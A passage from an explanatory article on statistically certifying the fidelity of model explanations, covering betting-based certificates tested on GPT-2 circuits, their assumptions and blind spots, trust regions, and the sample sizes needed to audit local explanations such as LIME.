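A more efficient version uses bets. For each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the true average is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore rules out a candidate once the gambler betting against it reaches 20 units. It rules out wrong candidates sooner when the scores vary little.

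Asiaee tried both versions on GPT-2 Small, using circuits for completing sentences with the right name. The score was the share of the model's normal behaviour recovered by restoring the circuit's activations. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting version needed 102 tests to certify an average score of at least 0.90, while the simple version needed 1,875.

The method also lets the tester concentrate on interventions where the explanation seems likely to fail, as long as some tests still come from the original distribution. It then gives the over-sampled interventions less weight, so the estimate still describes the original claim. In Asiaee's experiments, a strategy that learned from past failures found failures sooner than one that used fixed guesses. Neither strategy sped up the certification of good explanations.

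#### What the certificate assumes

A certificate applies only to the distributions that the tester specified. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of an image classifier and tested whether the resulting smaller networks responded to interventions as the original did. The interventions swapped the values of randomly chosen units between two images. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best smaller network agreed with the original in 99% of tests, and the method certified agreement of at least 95%. When the chance was 50%, the same network agreed in only 69% of tests. Similarly, a linear surrogate could have a valid certificate for removing one word but poorly predict the effect of removing ten.

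An average can also hide rare failures. If a surrogate fails on 1% of interventions, a certificate that it fails on less than 5% is correct, but it will not help a user who makes one of the changes in that 1%. If a tester tries many explanations and reports the best one, that explanation may have scored best by chance. Asiaee recommends correcting for the number of candidates or stating clearly that the intervals are too optimistic. The method also cannot show that the score is a good one, so a tester who scores outputs instead of effects will still get a valid certificate of fidelity, with the blind spots described above.

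A tester can set the required quality before choosing interventions, then measure how far from the input the explanation maintains it. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the largest cube around an input within which an explanation keeps a stated level of fidelity, with high probability. The method only needs to query the model. With a published region of this kind, users could see which changes they can reasonably use the surrogate to assess. To support predictions of what those changes do, however, the tester would have to score effects rather than outputs.

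### Auditing without free access to the model

People who receive explanations usually cannot run the model on their own inputs. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a company that screens job applications and might make its explanations look fairer than its model. Applicants or a regulator could pool the decisions and explanations they received and check whether they are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how many cases such an audit needs.

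In this framework, each explanation consists of a simple classifier and the region around the input where it is supposed to match the model. An explanation is bad if the classifier and the model disagree on at least a share *γ* of the people in the region. The auditor wants to estimate the proportion of bad explanations, but can check an explanation only by finding other applicants in its region and comparing the model's decisions about them with what the explanation implies.

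The number of cases an audit needs depends on what Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, *λ*, the share of the population in the smallest region. If *λ* is one in a million, an auditor with 10,000 applicants has only about a 1% chance of finding any of them in that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that with fewer than roughly 1/*λ* cases, any auditing method has at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong for some model and set of explanations.

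They also describe a method that always works with enough data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

1/*τ*₂² + 1/(*λγ*²*τ*₁²)

cases, where *τ*₁ is the relative tolerance on the threshold *γ* and *τ*₂ is the tolerance on the estimated proportion. With *γ*, *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ all equal to 0.1, this comes to about 100,000 cases if every region contains a tenth of the population, but about 10 billion if the smallest contains one person in a million.

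Accurate explanations can require very small regions when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the middle sphere belongs to a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a round region either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data there or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population. A larger region would be easier to audit, but its explanation would be less accurate.

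These results are about fidelity on real cases, so passing the audit would not show that an explanation predicts effects correctly. They also don't cover Shapley values, which have no obvious region. But they seriously weaken the idea that users can check a provider's honesty by comparing the explanations they receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor who can query it can create altered inputs inside a region, however small, without waiting for real applicants to fall there. The provider would still have to state which region, baseline and interventions each explanation covers, and LIME's list of weighted words includes none of this.
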